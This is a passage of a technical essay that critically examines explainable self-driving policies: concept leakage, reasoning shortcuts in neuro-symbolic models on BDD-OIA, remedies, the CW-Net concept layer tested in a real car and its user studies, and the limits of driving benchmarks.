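### Changing the scores and watching the brake

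A developer who has the policy can look for leakage more directly by changing the concept scores and rerunning *f*. The table shows what would happen in the example with the pedestrian and the car ahead.

| Change to the score | Result in the example | What could mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Round it to yes or no | The car brakes for every pedestrian, and decision errors rise | Rounding also removes honest doubt |
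| Replace it with the true label | The same | *f* may never have learned from exact values |
| Move it from 0.62 to 0.71 | The car brakes, though the display doesn't change | The score may express honest doubt |
| Set it to 0 | The car stops braking | This looks like proof that the pedestrian was the reason |

Rounding the concept scores detects only information carried in their decimals. If a policy activates the "traffic sign" concept whenever the car ahead is braking, that signal survives rounding. Replacing the scores with true labels removes it, so both tests are worth running.

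The results are hard to interpret because a score's decimals can also reflect real uncertainty about whether a pedestrian is present. A score of 0.55 for a distant shape and 0.99 for a person in the headlights both round to "pedestrian", but a good policy might brake harder for the person in the headlights. The drop in accuracy after rounding is therefore an upper limit on the effect of leakage, since part of it may come from losing this legitimate information. The third test can help separate the two if the tester also checks which scenes get the higher score. Clearer views of pedestrians in those scenes would suggest uncertainty, while braking cars would suggest leakage.

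The last row of the table is the intervention that Koh and colleagues recommend for correcting a model. Here it would be falsely reassuring, because the pedestrian score does control the brake, but half of what the score encodes is unrelated to pedestrians.

Setting one concept by hand can also fail to reveal its effect when concepts overlap. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) point out in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* that switching off "animal" in an ordinary bottleneck leaves "dog" switched on. Similarly, switching off "obstacle" in a driving policy that also has a "pedestrian" concept would leave "pedestrian" on. Their model arranges concepts in a hierarchy, and when a user switches one off, it also switches off every concept below it.

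### A second path through unnamed concepts

The nine unnamed concepts that Sawada and Nakamura added to a BDD-OIA bottleneck make all these tests less conclusive. Rounding the 21 named scores stops leakage through their decimals, but the same information can still reach *f* through the other nine. If a tester sets "pedestrian" to 0 and the car still stops, an unnamed concept may also have detected the pedestrian. Testers can't replace the unnamed scores with true labels because the unnamed concepts have no labels.

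An experiment on bird photographs suggests how far unnamed concepts can replace labelled ones. Sawada and Nakamura replaced more and more of the labelled concepts with unnamed ones, keeping the total at 112. The model identified the birds about as accurately as before, although its concepts matched the human ones less and less. When they removed labelled concepts from an ordinary bottleneck, its accuracy fell sharply. On BDD-OIA, a network with only unnamed concepts reached an overall action F1 of 0.612, against 0.661 for one with only named concepts.

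A developer could measure the second path by fixing the unnamed concepts at their average values and counting the scenes in which the decision changes. A display that lists only named concepts is incomplete in those scenes.

### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

Leakage requires an *f* that has learned to use the extra information, but reasoning shortcuts can occur even when people write *f* themselves. Researchers have studied these shortcuts mostly in neuro-symbolic systems, where a neural network predicts the concepts and fixed rules derive the action. The network usually learns from correct actions without concept labels, on the assumption that the rules will force it to learn the right concepts.

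*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training actions as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. More training of the same kind can't remove it, because the loss is already at its minimum.

Their running example has the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". A scene can contain neither, only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both. The table shows the correct way to read these four scenes and two wrong ways.

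| True scene | Correct | Everything is a red light | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Red light only | Red light | Red light | Pedestrian |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light |
| Both | Both | Red light | Both |

All three lead to the correct action in every scene, and they are not the only mappings that do. The policy must read the empty scene as "neither", because any other reading would make it stop. It can read each of the other three scenes as "red light", "pedestrian" or "both", because all of them lead to "stop". That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, and only one of them reads every scene correctly. More recordings don't help, because all 27 still give the correct actions even if the training data include every kind of scene. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) adds that a network can also mix several of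 these mappings, giving both "red light" and "pedestrian" some probability whenever either is present.

None of the tests for leakage would catch the "everything is a red light" policy. Rounding its concepts changes nothing because they are already yes or no. If the true labels replace the predicted concepts, the rule still gives the right action. Setting "red light" to "no" makes the car drive on, so the concept does control the decision. The fault is that the "red light" score means "red light or pedestrian", which only a comparison with the scene can show. A tester can delete the pedestrian from the image and see which concept switches off, or compare the predicted concepts with human labels in a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model predicts each combination of concepts for each true combination.

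The harm comes when someone changes the rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the concepts in an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

### Shortcuts on BDD-OIA

Real street scenes leave far more room for error. For BDD-OIA's 21 concepts and rules written for them, Marconato and colleagues count 7⁷ · 280²⁸⁰ · 7⁷ · 57⁵⁷ · 7⁷ · 57⁵⁷ mappings that preserve every action, a number with 904 digits. The exact size hardly matters, but the count assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the action, which BDD-OIA's labels don't guarantee.

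They then trained DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system that can't output an action that breaks the rules for the concepts it has predicted. Some versions were also trained with concept labels, or with an entropy penalty that pushes the network to use all its concept values about equally often. The scores are F1 percentages averaged over ten runs.

| System | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, actions only | 71.4 ± 0.1 | 39.4 ± 6.2 |
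| With entropy penalty | 72.1 ± 0.1 | 48.1 ± 0.3 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.1 |
| With both | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 0.1 |
| Concepts trained first, then frozen | 64.8 ± 0.2 | 60.3 ± 0.1 |
| Sawada and Nakamura's network | 70.8 ± 0.1 | 62.1 ± 0.1 |

Concept labels raise the concept score by 21 points and lower the action score by three. Someone choosing between these systems by action score would therefore pick one with poor concepts. The ten runs in the top row reached nearly the same action score, but their concept scores varied by several points, as we would expect if many different sets of concepts lead to the same actions.

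Shortcuts can't explain all the errors behind a concept score of 39, because even the networks with full concept labels reach only about 60. The remaining 40 points must have other causes, such as hard images and faulty labels in this dataset. Marconato and colleagues found such faults for left turns, where many images lack the concepts that would justify the turn. The confusion matrices are better evidence of shortcuts than the averages. They show that, for some actions, the version trained on actions alone predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was, much like the policy that classifies everything as a red light.

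(The scores in this table are comparable only with each other. Sawada and Nakamura's own paper gives their network a class-averaged reason score of 0.342, so the two groups must have calculated F1 differently.)

### Changing the traffic rules

BDD-OIA has no ambulance scenes, so Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues built a synthetic version, SDD-OIA, in their *Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. They render 3D traffic scenes with chosen concepts, train a model under normal rules and test it under emergency rules.

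| System | Actions, normal rules | Concepts | Concept collapse | Actions, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Plain network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Network on CLIP features | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

Every system drives worse under the new rules. The bottleneck identifies concepts best, helped by about 700 examples with labels for nine of the concepts, but it chooses actions worst. The researchers attribute its poor choices to a final layer too simple for the traffic rules. The last two systems have no concept layer, so the researchers had to estimate their concepts from internal features, which adds noise. These two systems also have no written rules to replace, so their scores under emergency rules are harder to compare with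 the others.

Concept collapse is the share of possible concept combinations that a model never uses. In the four-scene example, the policy that turns everything into a red light uses two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. Low collapse doesn't show that the concepts are right, because the policy with swapped names uses all four combinations and has a collapse of 0, but mistakes every lone pedestrian for a red light.

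The suite also includes a program that counts shortcuts before anyone trains a model. For a rule that requires three inputs all to be true, it finds 6 shortcuts if the training data contain every combination, and 48 or 336 if they contain only one example. A developer could use these counts to decide which scenes to record next. The program doesn't work on BDD-OIA because that dataset violates the program's assumptions.

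### What each remedy costs

The four-scene example also lets us compare remedies. The counts below follow from formulas in Marconato and colleagues' 2023 paper if all four kinds of scene occur in training.

| Remedy | Mappings left | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | – |
| Concept labels for one kind of stopping scene | 9 | Some human labels |
| Concept labels for all three | 1 | Many human labels |
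| Rebuilding the scene from the concepts | 6 | A second network |
| Adding the ambulance rule | 4 | Correct actions under that rule |
| Reading each concept from its own part of the image | 1 | Knowledge of where each concept appears |

**Concept labels** are the most dependable remedy, and the most expensive. Labeling only some concepts may fail even when it should be enough in theory. Marconato and colleagues trained systems to add handwritten digits, using only some pairs of digits. Labels for 4 and 9 should have ruled out every shortcut, but DeepProbLog still scored 0.1% on the digits themselves. It scored 88% after they added the entropy penalty. Training can get stuck in a bad solution, which the formulas don't account for because they only count the solutions that exist.

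**Separate extractors** work because each concept can then depend only on its own evidence. If the light's part of the image shows no red light and the pedestrian's part shows nobody, both readings must be "no", or the car would stop on an empty road. A red light alone must then be read as "red light", because nothing else could make the car stop. The same applies to a pedestrian alone, so only the correct mapping remains. In the digit experiments, when the training data included every pair of digits, 83% to 100% of successful runs learned a shortcut if one network read both digits together, and none did if it read them separately.

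That argument holds only if the recordings include scenes in which each concept occurs alone, and at a crossing with signals, pedestrians mostly step out when the cars have a red light. If the recordings never show a pedestrian without a red light, two mappings remain possible, and in one of them the policy never detects pedestrians. The digit experiments support this. With only 16 of the 100 possible pairs in training, systems that read each digit separately scored 85% to 99% on the sums and less than 1% on the digits.

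Street images don't come divided into parts. An object-centric policy partly supplies that division by describing each detected object separately, but its detector learned from labelled pedestrians and traffic lights, so the policy still depends on concept labels.

**Added tasks** leave fewer possible mappings because the same concepts must satisfy more than one rule. Under the ambulance rule, a lone red light no longer means "stop", so the policy can't confuse it with a pedestrian. The four remaining mappings all detect pedestrians correctly, but only one also detects red lights correctly. When a pedestrian is present, the other three can miss a real red light, report one that isn't there, or both. In digit arithmetic, adding multiplication to addition raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0% to 99.8%. For driving, the developer needs recordings of correct behaviour under a different rule,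 but emergency runs are rare.

**Uncertainty estimates** are meant to warn users about the shortcuts without removing them. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train several concept networks in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, rewarding each for getting the actions right while predicting different concepts from the earlier ones. One network may read pedestrians as red lights and another red lights as pedestrians. Averaging their predictions gives each concept a probability of one half, a sign that the user shouldn't trust either.

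On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog alone had a concept calibration error of 0.84, which is the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. Its wrong concepts therefore came with high confidence. BEARS reduced the error to 0.58 over all concepts, and from 0.75 to 0.14 for those that concern driving forward and stopping. BEARS trains several networks, usually five to ten, and training time grows with their number. The concepts remain wrong, and a display of "red light 50%, pedestrian 50%" explains little to a passenger. The confidence estimates are more useful for deciding what to label. In a task with coloured shapes, asking people about the most uncertain cases raised concept accuracy above 90% after 50 questions, while the same approach without BEARS levelled off at about 75%.

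*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) adds prototypes to DeepProbLog and two similar systems, and reports fewer reasoning shortcuts on BDD-OIA. Prototypes are typical examples with which the network compares each new input. If people choose the examples, this is a form of concept labelling that takes less work, and it depends on how well a few examples can represent something as varied as "obstacle".

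### When a flawed bottleneck still exposes errors

Someone who builds concept bottlenecks could reply that even a wrong concept is useful because people can see it. If the car stops for a pedestrian and the display reads "red light" on a street without traffic lights, an engineer knows that something is wrong. With a black-box policy, the car would have stopped in the same way, but the engineer would have had no concept to check.

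This reply works when people can see that the concept is wrong. The policy that shows everything as a red light makes a visible error only when a pedestrian appears without a red light. If 95 of every 100 pedestrians in the recordings appear with a red light, the display will be true, though incomplete, in those 95 scenes. Testers should therefore look for scenes with only one concept, or create them by deleting an object. Leakage is harder to see, because the display in the first example shows "pedestrian" only when there is one.

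The reply also depends on someone checking the right scenes. Engineers with millions of frames often review those where the model's confidence is lowest, but DeepProbLog was highly confident in its wrong concepts on BDD-OIA, so this practice would miss many of its mistakes. Comparing its concepts with human labels on a random sample of frames would reveal those mistakes, if enough of the frames show lone pedestrians.

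## A concept layer tested in a real car

The concept systems described so far ran on recordings or in simulators. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ran in a real car. The system, called Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), adds a concept layer to a planner from the robotaxi company Motional and shows the layer's scores to the safety driver during the drive. The paper, published in *Nature* on 2 September 2026, claims that the scores are "causally faithful" to the planner's decisions and help people predict what the car will do.

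### Choosing among 146 paths

The planner that CW-Net modifies doesn't output a path directly. It proposes many paths and scores each one:

1. The perception system supplies a description *s* of the scene, which covers the detected road users, the map and the route.
2. A path generator *G* proposes 146 candidate paths. A fixed rule that favours smooth acceleration produces 143 of them, and a network trained to predict how road users move produces the other three.
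3. The same network summarises the scene as a vector *h*.
4. An encoder *E* combines *h* with each candidate path τᵢ to give a vector *z*ᵢ.
5. A reward layer *R* turns each *z*ᵢ into a single number, and the car follows the path with the highest reward.

The developers used inverse reinforcement learning to train this planner on 80 hours of expert driving. The network learns to assign higher rewards to paths that are closer to the one the human driver took.

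CW-Net leaves the first four steps alone and replaces *R* with two small networks. A concept classifier *C* turns *z*ᵢ into concept scores, and a new reward layer *R*′ computes the reward from those scores:

reward of path *i* = *R*′(*C*(*E*(*h*, τᵢ)))

The developers don't have to retrain the rest of the planner, but they need its original training data with a concept label for every scene. Kenny and colleagues trained one version on 500,000 scenes with eight concepts, including "approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV) and "close to another vehicle" (CLOSE, meaning within three metres). They trained another on three million scenes with ten concepts, including "close to cyclist" (BIKE) and PEDESTRIAN.

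*C* and *R*′ learn together from the average of two losses:

L = ½(L_concept + L_trajectory)

L_concept is the error on the concept labels. L_trajectory is small when CW-Net chooses the same path as the original planner, so the new layers learn to imitate that planner rather than the human driver. In Koh and colleagues' terms, CW-Net is a jointly trained bottleneck.

CW-Net is a new planner that usually behaves like the original. Its concept scores help determine its own choices, but they don't show how the original reward layer made the same choices. The explanations therefore apply to a car on the road only if CW-Net is driving it.

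### Why the highest score may explain nothing

The dashboard shows the concept scores of the path the planner chose. Suppose the planner is choosing between stopping and going, and *R*′ is a weighted sum that weights CLOSE by 2 and ASV by 3.

| Path | CLOSE | ASV | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.2 |
| Go | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.1 |

The car stops, and the dashboard reads "close to another vehicle 90%, approaching stopped vehicle 80%". A driver would naturally take the larger number as the main reason. But CLOSE adds 1.8 to both rewards, so it cancels out:

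reward(stop) − reward(go) = 2 × (0.9 − 0.9) + 3 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 2.1

The whole difference comes from ASV. If CLOSE were 0.1 for both paths, the car would still stop. A score can explain a choice only when compared with the scores of the paths the planner rejected, which the dashboard doesn't show.

The car chooses among 146 candidate paths, so the concept that explains its choice also depends on which rejected path we compare it with. For example, the concept that made the car stop instead of driving on may not be the one that made it stop where it did instead of two metres further along.

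The real *R*′ has several layers, so its concepts have no fixed weights to inspect. A developer could test a concept by giving it the same value for all 146 paths, running *R*′ again and checking whether a different path gets the highest reward. In the example, equalising CLOSE changes nothing, while equalising ASV makes the rewards tie. The test takes little computing time because only *R*′ has to run again. Kenny and colleagues' evidence about individual concepts comes instead from comparing scores with the car's speed and from changing the scene in front of the car.

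### Driving well with inaccurate concepts

In closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, a planning benchmark, the original planner drove reasonably well except when starting from a standstill.

| Situation | Progress compared with the human driver | Free of collisions | Distance from the human path after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane or slowing from high speed | Over 93% | Over 90% | Under 1 m |
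| Starting from a stop | 74% | 81% | 1.2 m |

Kenny and colleagues report that CW-Net's results differed from these by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the concept layer did little harm to this planner's performance, but it doesn't show that a planner with concepts can match the best planners without them. Momchil Tomov, one of the paper's senior authors, describes the planner in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), written for Motional, as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. Those gaps were useful for the study because they gave the researchers odd behaviour to explain.

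The system was much worse at recognizing concepts than at driving. On scenes held back from training, average accuracy across the concepts was 54%, with a precision of 23%, a recall of 77% and an F1 of 0.31. Results varied widely between concepts. SLOW, which means driving at one to two metres per second, had an F1 of 0.82, while BIKE had an F1 close to zero. CLOSE and PEDESTRIAN had high recall but poor precision, so the classifier reported them far too often.

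### Three surprises on a test track

In the road tests, an experienced safety driver drove the car on a private track with a support engineer and a researcher on board. The dashboard showed a map with the detected objects, the planned path and the concept scores as percentages. The researchers set only a rough plan for each day and waited for the car to do something unexpected. They recorded what the driver believed before and after considering the scores.

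In one incident, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pickup zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the dashboard showed a high score for CLOSE, and there were parked cars beside the road. The driver manually drove the car further from them and switched self-driving back on. The CLOSE score fell, and the car drove off.

This is a reasonable test of whether the parked cars mattered, although moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else. It can't show that the CLOSE score stopped the car, because the car was running a different version of the system during this incident. In that version, the concept classifier runs beside the original reward layer, as the reason outputs do in Xu and colleagues' network, and deleting the classifier would leave the plan unchanged. Kenny and colleagues call its explanations post hoc justifications and acknowledge that they may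 be less faithful. They disclose this in the paper's methods, but not in its account of the incident.

The percentages also needed interpreting. In a later study, the researchers counted CLOSE as active only above 94%, a threshold they took from the track data. Few drivers would guess that a reading of 90% counted as inactive.

In the next incident, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the ASV score had peaked just before the stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. The researchers took the cone away, and the car stopped in the same place again. They compared the two runs after aligning them in time. The speed curves were 1.6 apart and the ASV curves 7.37, on a scale where randomly chosen events were more than 200 apart on average. (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Explainable deep learning improves human mental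 models of self-driving cars*, gave 1.12 for the ASV curves.)

This was an object removal test with a real object, so there was no painted-over patch that could affect the planner's output. It shows that the car would have stopped without the cone, but not why it stopped. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because the scene resembled training scenes with the ASV label.

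Another reading also fits. Cars that approach a stopped vehicle usually stop, so the classifier may have learned to give a high ASV score to any path that ends in a stop. The score would then peak because the planner was about to choose such a path, and "approaching stopped vehicle" would mean little more than "stopping". Comparing the ASV scores of stopping and non-stopping paths on an empty road would help distinguish the two readings. CW-Net also can't explain *why* the planner treats a scene as an ASV scene, a related limit that the preprint acknowledges.

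The last incident involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but the BIKE score stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the developers had not set up the planner to receive cyclists as inputs, and it chose paths that would have hit the cyclist. A backup system that brakes when a collision is imminent had stopped the car.

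So the cyclist caused the car to stop but did not affect the planner's choice. A tester could confirm the cause of the stop by removing the cyclist from the road, since the car would then no longer stop. The planner would still make the same choice. A safety driver needs to know both what made the car stop and whether the planner responded to the cyclist.

| Incident | Driver's first belief | Display | What the evidence supports | Could the displayed concepts have caused the stop? |
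|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before a pickup zone | The zone caused it | CLOSE high | The parked cars caused it | No, they ran beside the planner |
| Stop beside a cone | The cone caused it | ASV high | The cone was not needed | Yes |
| Stop for a cyclist | The planner had allowed for the cyclist | BIKE below 1% | The backup system caused it | No, the backup system overruled the planner |

Only the cone incident could show a displayed concept causing a stop, and even there the path generator, *G*, may have caused it instead. The concept layer only chooses among the paths that *G* proposes, so if all of those paths involve braking, the car brakes whatever the scores are.

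### What "causally faithful" covers

Kenny and colleagues base their claim on the design of CW-Net. In the main version, the concept scores are the only input to the layer that ranks the paths, so the scene can affect the ranking only through those scores. Attention weights, parallel reason outputs and most written explanations have no such guarantee. The claim is correct for the numbers that *C* produces.

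Tomov goes further, writing that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it and the system can show which one. The cyclist incident is a counterexample to the first claim. The second is false whenever the highest-scoring concept doesn't distinguish the chosen path from the others.

A harder problem is that the concept names are too coarse to distinguish all 146 paths available to the planner. The version with eight concepts has three for steering (left, right or straight), two for speed (stop or slow) and three that are each present or absent. If each score gave only a definite answer, there would be 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 possible combinations, so many paths would have identical scores and therefore identical rewards.

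Within a single scene there would be even fewer combinations. The paper defines "at an intersection" and "close to another vehicle" as properties of the scene. If all the candidate paths share the same labels for those two and for ASV, only the six combinations of steering and speed remain. Yet CW-Net drives almost exactly like the original planner. To choose between two paths that both go straight and slowly, *R*′ has to use small differences between graded scores, and we can't tell from the concept names what those differences represent.

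Some of these differences may be harmless, since a path that passes nearer to a parked car could reasonably get a higher CLOSE score. But half of the training loss rewards *C* for helping *R*′ pick the right path, which encourages leakage. Good driving doesn't rule out leakage, because Karuppasamy and colleagues' bottleneck predicted manoeuvres just as well when its 17 values had no concept labels. Rounding the scores to yes or no and counting how often CW-Net still chose the same path would give a first estimate of how much it relies on their fractional values.

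Kenny and colleagues argue that inaccurate concepts are often the most useful ones. For example, if CW-Net can't tell red lights from green ones, this may reveal why the car fails to stop, perhaps because the training data contained too few traffic lights. They also expect inaccuracy to become less of a problem with better-trained planners, which should separate concepts more cleanly.

The argument works best for concepts that the classifier misses. If *C* still can't detect cyclists from *z*ᵢ after training on three million labelled scenes, the most likely explanation is that *z*ᵢ contains little information about them. The planner then can't respond to them either, which is what happened on the track. But a low score doesn't identify the fault. The preprint suggested that training might have included too few cyclists, or that its method of compensating for rare concepts had failed. The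 later analysis found that cyclists were missing from the planner's inputs, a simpler fault that more recordings of cyclists would not have fixed.

A low BIKE score also doesn't prove that the planner ignores cyclists, because information about a cyclist could reach *R*′ through another concept, such as SLOW. The driver was right to be cautious, but it took an investigation to establish that.

False alarms are harder to defend. When PEDESTRIAN is high on an empty street, the error may reveal a real fault in CW-Net, because *R*′ receives the false score and may act on it. The concept layer may also have introduced the fault, since the original planner had no PEDESTRIAN score. An engineer can investigate each case, but a driver who sees the same false alarm every few minutes will probably stop looking at the display.

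There is also a risk of counting every outcome as a success, since an accurate concept can be said to explain the decision and an inaccurate one to expose a fault. Either reading can be correct, but only an independent check can show which one applies. In the cone incident that check was to remove the cone, and in the cyclist incident it was to trace which system had applied the brakes. MIT News quotes lead author Eoin Kenny as saying that real-time data "lets you test the system during deployment". That describes the incidents better than "causally faithful" does, because in each of them the display was a clue to what to investigate, and other evidence established the cause.

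### Watching the incidents again

The three incidents involved very few people, so the preprint also includes an online study in which 120 participants went through the key events. One group saw CW-Net's explanation and the other saw a generic one. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a large difference.

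But people can agree less with a wrong belief without holding the right one. A false explanation, stated confidently, such as "stopped because of low tyre pressure", might also have made people doubt that the cone was responsible. Ratings also varied much more in the CW-Net group (a standard deviation of 1.63 against 0.89), so the explanation seems to have persuaded some people far more than others.

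The published paper replaces this study with two better ones. The first had nine participants from Motional, who were drivers, engineers and test specialists, and 30 members of the public recruited online. They watched a video of each incident, chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what the car would do if something in the scene were different. They also gave their confidence in both answers and explained their prediction in writing. They then watched the video again with CW-Net's scores and answered the same questions.

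After seeing the scores, eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 non-experts improved in their choice of reason. These counts include people who kept the same answer but became more confident in a correct one or less confident in a wrong one. People who improved also tended to make better predictions, clearly among the non-experts (*p* < 0.001) and less clearly among the experts (*p* = 0.02).

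GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, judged which of each participant's two written answers was closer to the true reason. The researchers adjusted its instructions using the experts' answers, then applied them once, unchanged, to the non-experts' answers. This is good practice because it prevented them from tuning the judge to get the result they wanted. The non-experts' first answers tended to resemble the safety driver's first belief, which suggests that the driver's mistakes were natural.

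The main weakness is that every participant saw the explanation, so there was no control group for measuring the effect of a second viewing alone. The researchers had also selected incidents in which the obvious reason was wrong. Because there were only two reasons to choose from, a participant who took the new percentages as a hint that their first answer was wrong could simply switch to the other.

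### Predicting a car that a person was driving

The second published study used a comparison group and new scenes. The researchers drove around Las Vegas for several hours with CW-Net running in the background and selected clips that resembled the track incidents. No cyclists appeared, so they used the concept PEDESTRIAN instead of BIKE. Of 100 people recruited online, 99 passed the attention checks. Of those, 51 saw CW-Net's scores on the videos, and the other 48 saw the car's speed and steering.

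The test follows the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which the scene disappears and participants answer questions about it from memory. After each video, they answered four questions about what the car was detecting (perception), one about why it acted as it did (comprehension) and one about what it would do if something changed (projection). Six of the videos showed surprising behaviour and six showed ordinary driving.

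Kenny and colleagues report the differences between the groups as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Positive values mean that the group that saw CW-Net's scores did better.

| Events | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary | 0.09 | −0.51 | −0.14 |

In the surprising events, seeing CW-Net's scores helped people answer all three kinds of question. The effect was smallest for projection questions (*d* = 0.61), which are the hardest to answer just by repeating what was on the screen. If the answers follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen person who saw the scores would do better than a randomly chosen person who didn't about two times in three. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 1.01, so the real benefit could be slight or large.

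The results for ordinary events deserve more attention than the paper gives them. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the scores did no harm in these events, because no difference was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers make several comparisons. But the comprehension effect of −0.51 is nearly as large as the projection benefit, in the opposite direction. With groups of 51 and 48, it corresponds to an uncorrected *p*-value of about 0.01 and a confidence interval from roughly −0.9 to −0.1.

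With six comparisons, the corrected threshold is 0.05/6, or about 0.008, so the result just misses it. Even so, CW-Net's scores probably made ordinary driving somewhat harder to understand. False alarms could be the cause, because a display that often reports vehicles or pedestrians without good reason would make routine behaviour look like a reaction to them. Most driving is routine, so anyone building a product would need to check this result in a larger study.

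A more basic problem with the Las Vegas clips is that, for safety reasons, a human drove the car throughout. The researchers chose moments when the human's driving resembled what the planner had done on the track, such as stopping beside other vehicles. CW-Net's scores had no effect on the car's movements, so a question such as "Why is the AV doing that?" had no true answer in terms of the planner. The study shows that the scores moved people towards the answers the researchers counted as correct. It doesn't show that people got better at predicting a self-driving car's next move, because a human was driving. The researchers could have run CW-Net on edited versions of the same scenes to see what it would do in each, then scored participants' predictions against the results.

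Kenny and colleagues also found that the concept scores had about the same distribution in Las Vegas as they had on the private track more than a year earlier, with a different car and different software. They take this as a sign of robustness. It could also be a warning, because city streets ought to contain more pedestrians and nearby vehicles than a private track, and scores that respond to them should shift.

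### Timing, trust and wrong explanations

Earlier studies tested driving explanations on people, but not with a concept layer in a real planner. According to Kenny and colleagues, these studies used surveys and simulated scenes, as in Koo and colleagues' *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), or had a human driver stand in for the automated system, as in Gwangbin Kim and colleagues' *What and when to explain?* (2023). The CW-Net track tests went further than both because the planner was driving the car. The Las Vegas study is closer to the earlier studies with a human stand-in.

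Koo and colleagues considered drivers' trust and performance as well as their understanding. The online CW-Net studies measured understanding and prediction. The only evidence of how people act on the scores comes from the driver who slowed down before engaging self-driving near the cyclist. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that caution came from the display.

The studies also never showed anyone a deliberately wrong explanation. The Las Vegas study could have included a third group that saw scores from a different clip. Confident answers that repeated the reason on the screen would suggest that participants simply trusted the display. If the group instead noticed that the scores didn't fit the scene, that would be much better evidence that people can use the display to catch a faulty planner, which is the main use Kenny and colleagues propose for it.

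The researchers also chose not to test other explanation methods, so the online results show only that concept scores did better than speed and steering in surprising events. A simpler display, such as an outline around the nearest detected vehicle on the map, might have helped as much without any change to the planner.

Timing matters most if a driver is supposed to take over. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the project's web page calls CW-Net a proof of concept and notes that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. A car that brakes firmly from 30 km/h stops in less than three seconds. If reading the display takes longer than that, the driver can't use the explanation to decide whether to intervene, but can learn afterwards why the car stopped and perhaps be more careful at the next junction.

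## Driving scores and safety standards

When Kenny and colleagues added CW-Net's concept layer to a planner, the planner's simulation results changed by less than 1%. Developers of explainable policies often claim that the explanation doesn't make the driving worse, but a badly chosen driving score can hide a decline.

### What the common scores measure

| Score | What it measures | Policy's driving changes its next input | Other road users react |
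|---|---|---|---|
| Action F1 on BDD-OIA | Match with the annotators' actions | No | No |
| Distance from the human path | Match with one driver's path | No | No |
| NAVSIM | Safety and progress of one short plan | No | No |
| nuPlan, non-reactive | Progress, collisions and similar results | Partly | No |
| nuPlan, reactive | The same | Partly | Yes |
| CARLA and Bench2Drive | Route completed, with penalties for infractions | Yes | Yes |

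Action F1 doesn't measure how dangerous an error is. Failing to predict "stop" with a pedestrian in the road counts as one missed label, and so does failing to predict that the car could change lanes. Distance from the human path doesn't measure danger either. If the human overtook a parked van and the policy plans to wait behind it, the plan may be 20 metres from the human path and still be safe.

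NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded driving, is a compromise between comparing a plan with the recorded path and running a full simulation. In its original form, the policy receives real sensor data once and outputs a plan. A simulated car then follows the plan for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. This can show that a plan would hit a pedestrian, which the distance between the planned and recorded paths can't. But the policy can't revise its plan during those four seconds, so the test doesn't measure how it would respond to its own mistakes.

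*NuPlan* (2021) describes a benchmark with one open-loop and two closed-loop tasks. In the non-reactive closed-loop task, other vehicles replay their recorded paths whatever the simulated car does. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may hit it, so a tester has to separate such collisions from those the planner caused. In the reactive task, a simple planning model drives the other vehicles. Neither closed-loop task redraws the camera images or laser data when the simulated car leaves the recorded path, so both suit planners that receive a list of objects better than policies that need images.

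CARLA redraws everything, but its driving score combines different failures into one number. Suppose a collision multiplies the score by 0.6. A car that finishes its route after hitting another vehicle gets 100 × 0.6 = 60, and a car that gets stuck after 60% of the route without hitting anything also gets 60. If adding an explanation layer made the stuck car finish its route but hit a vehicle, the score would still be 60.

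### Low error, bad driving

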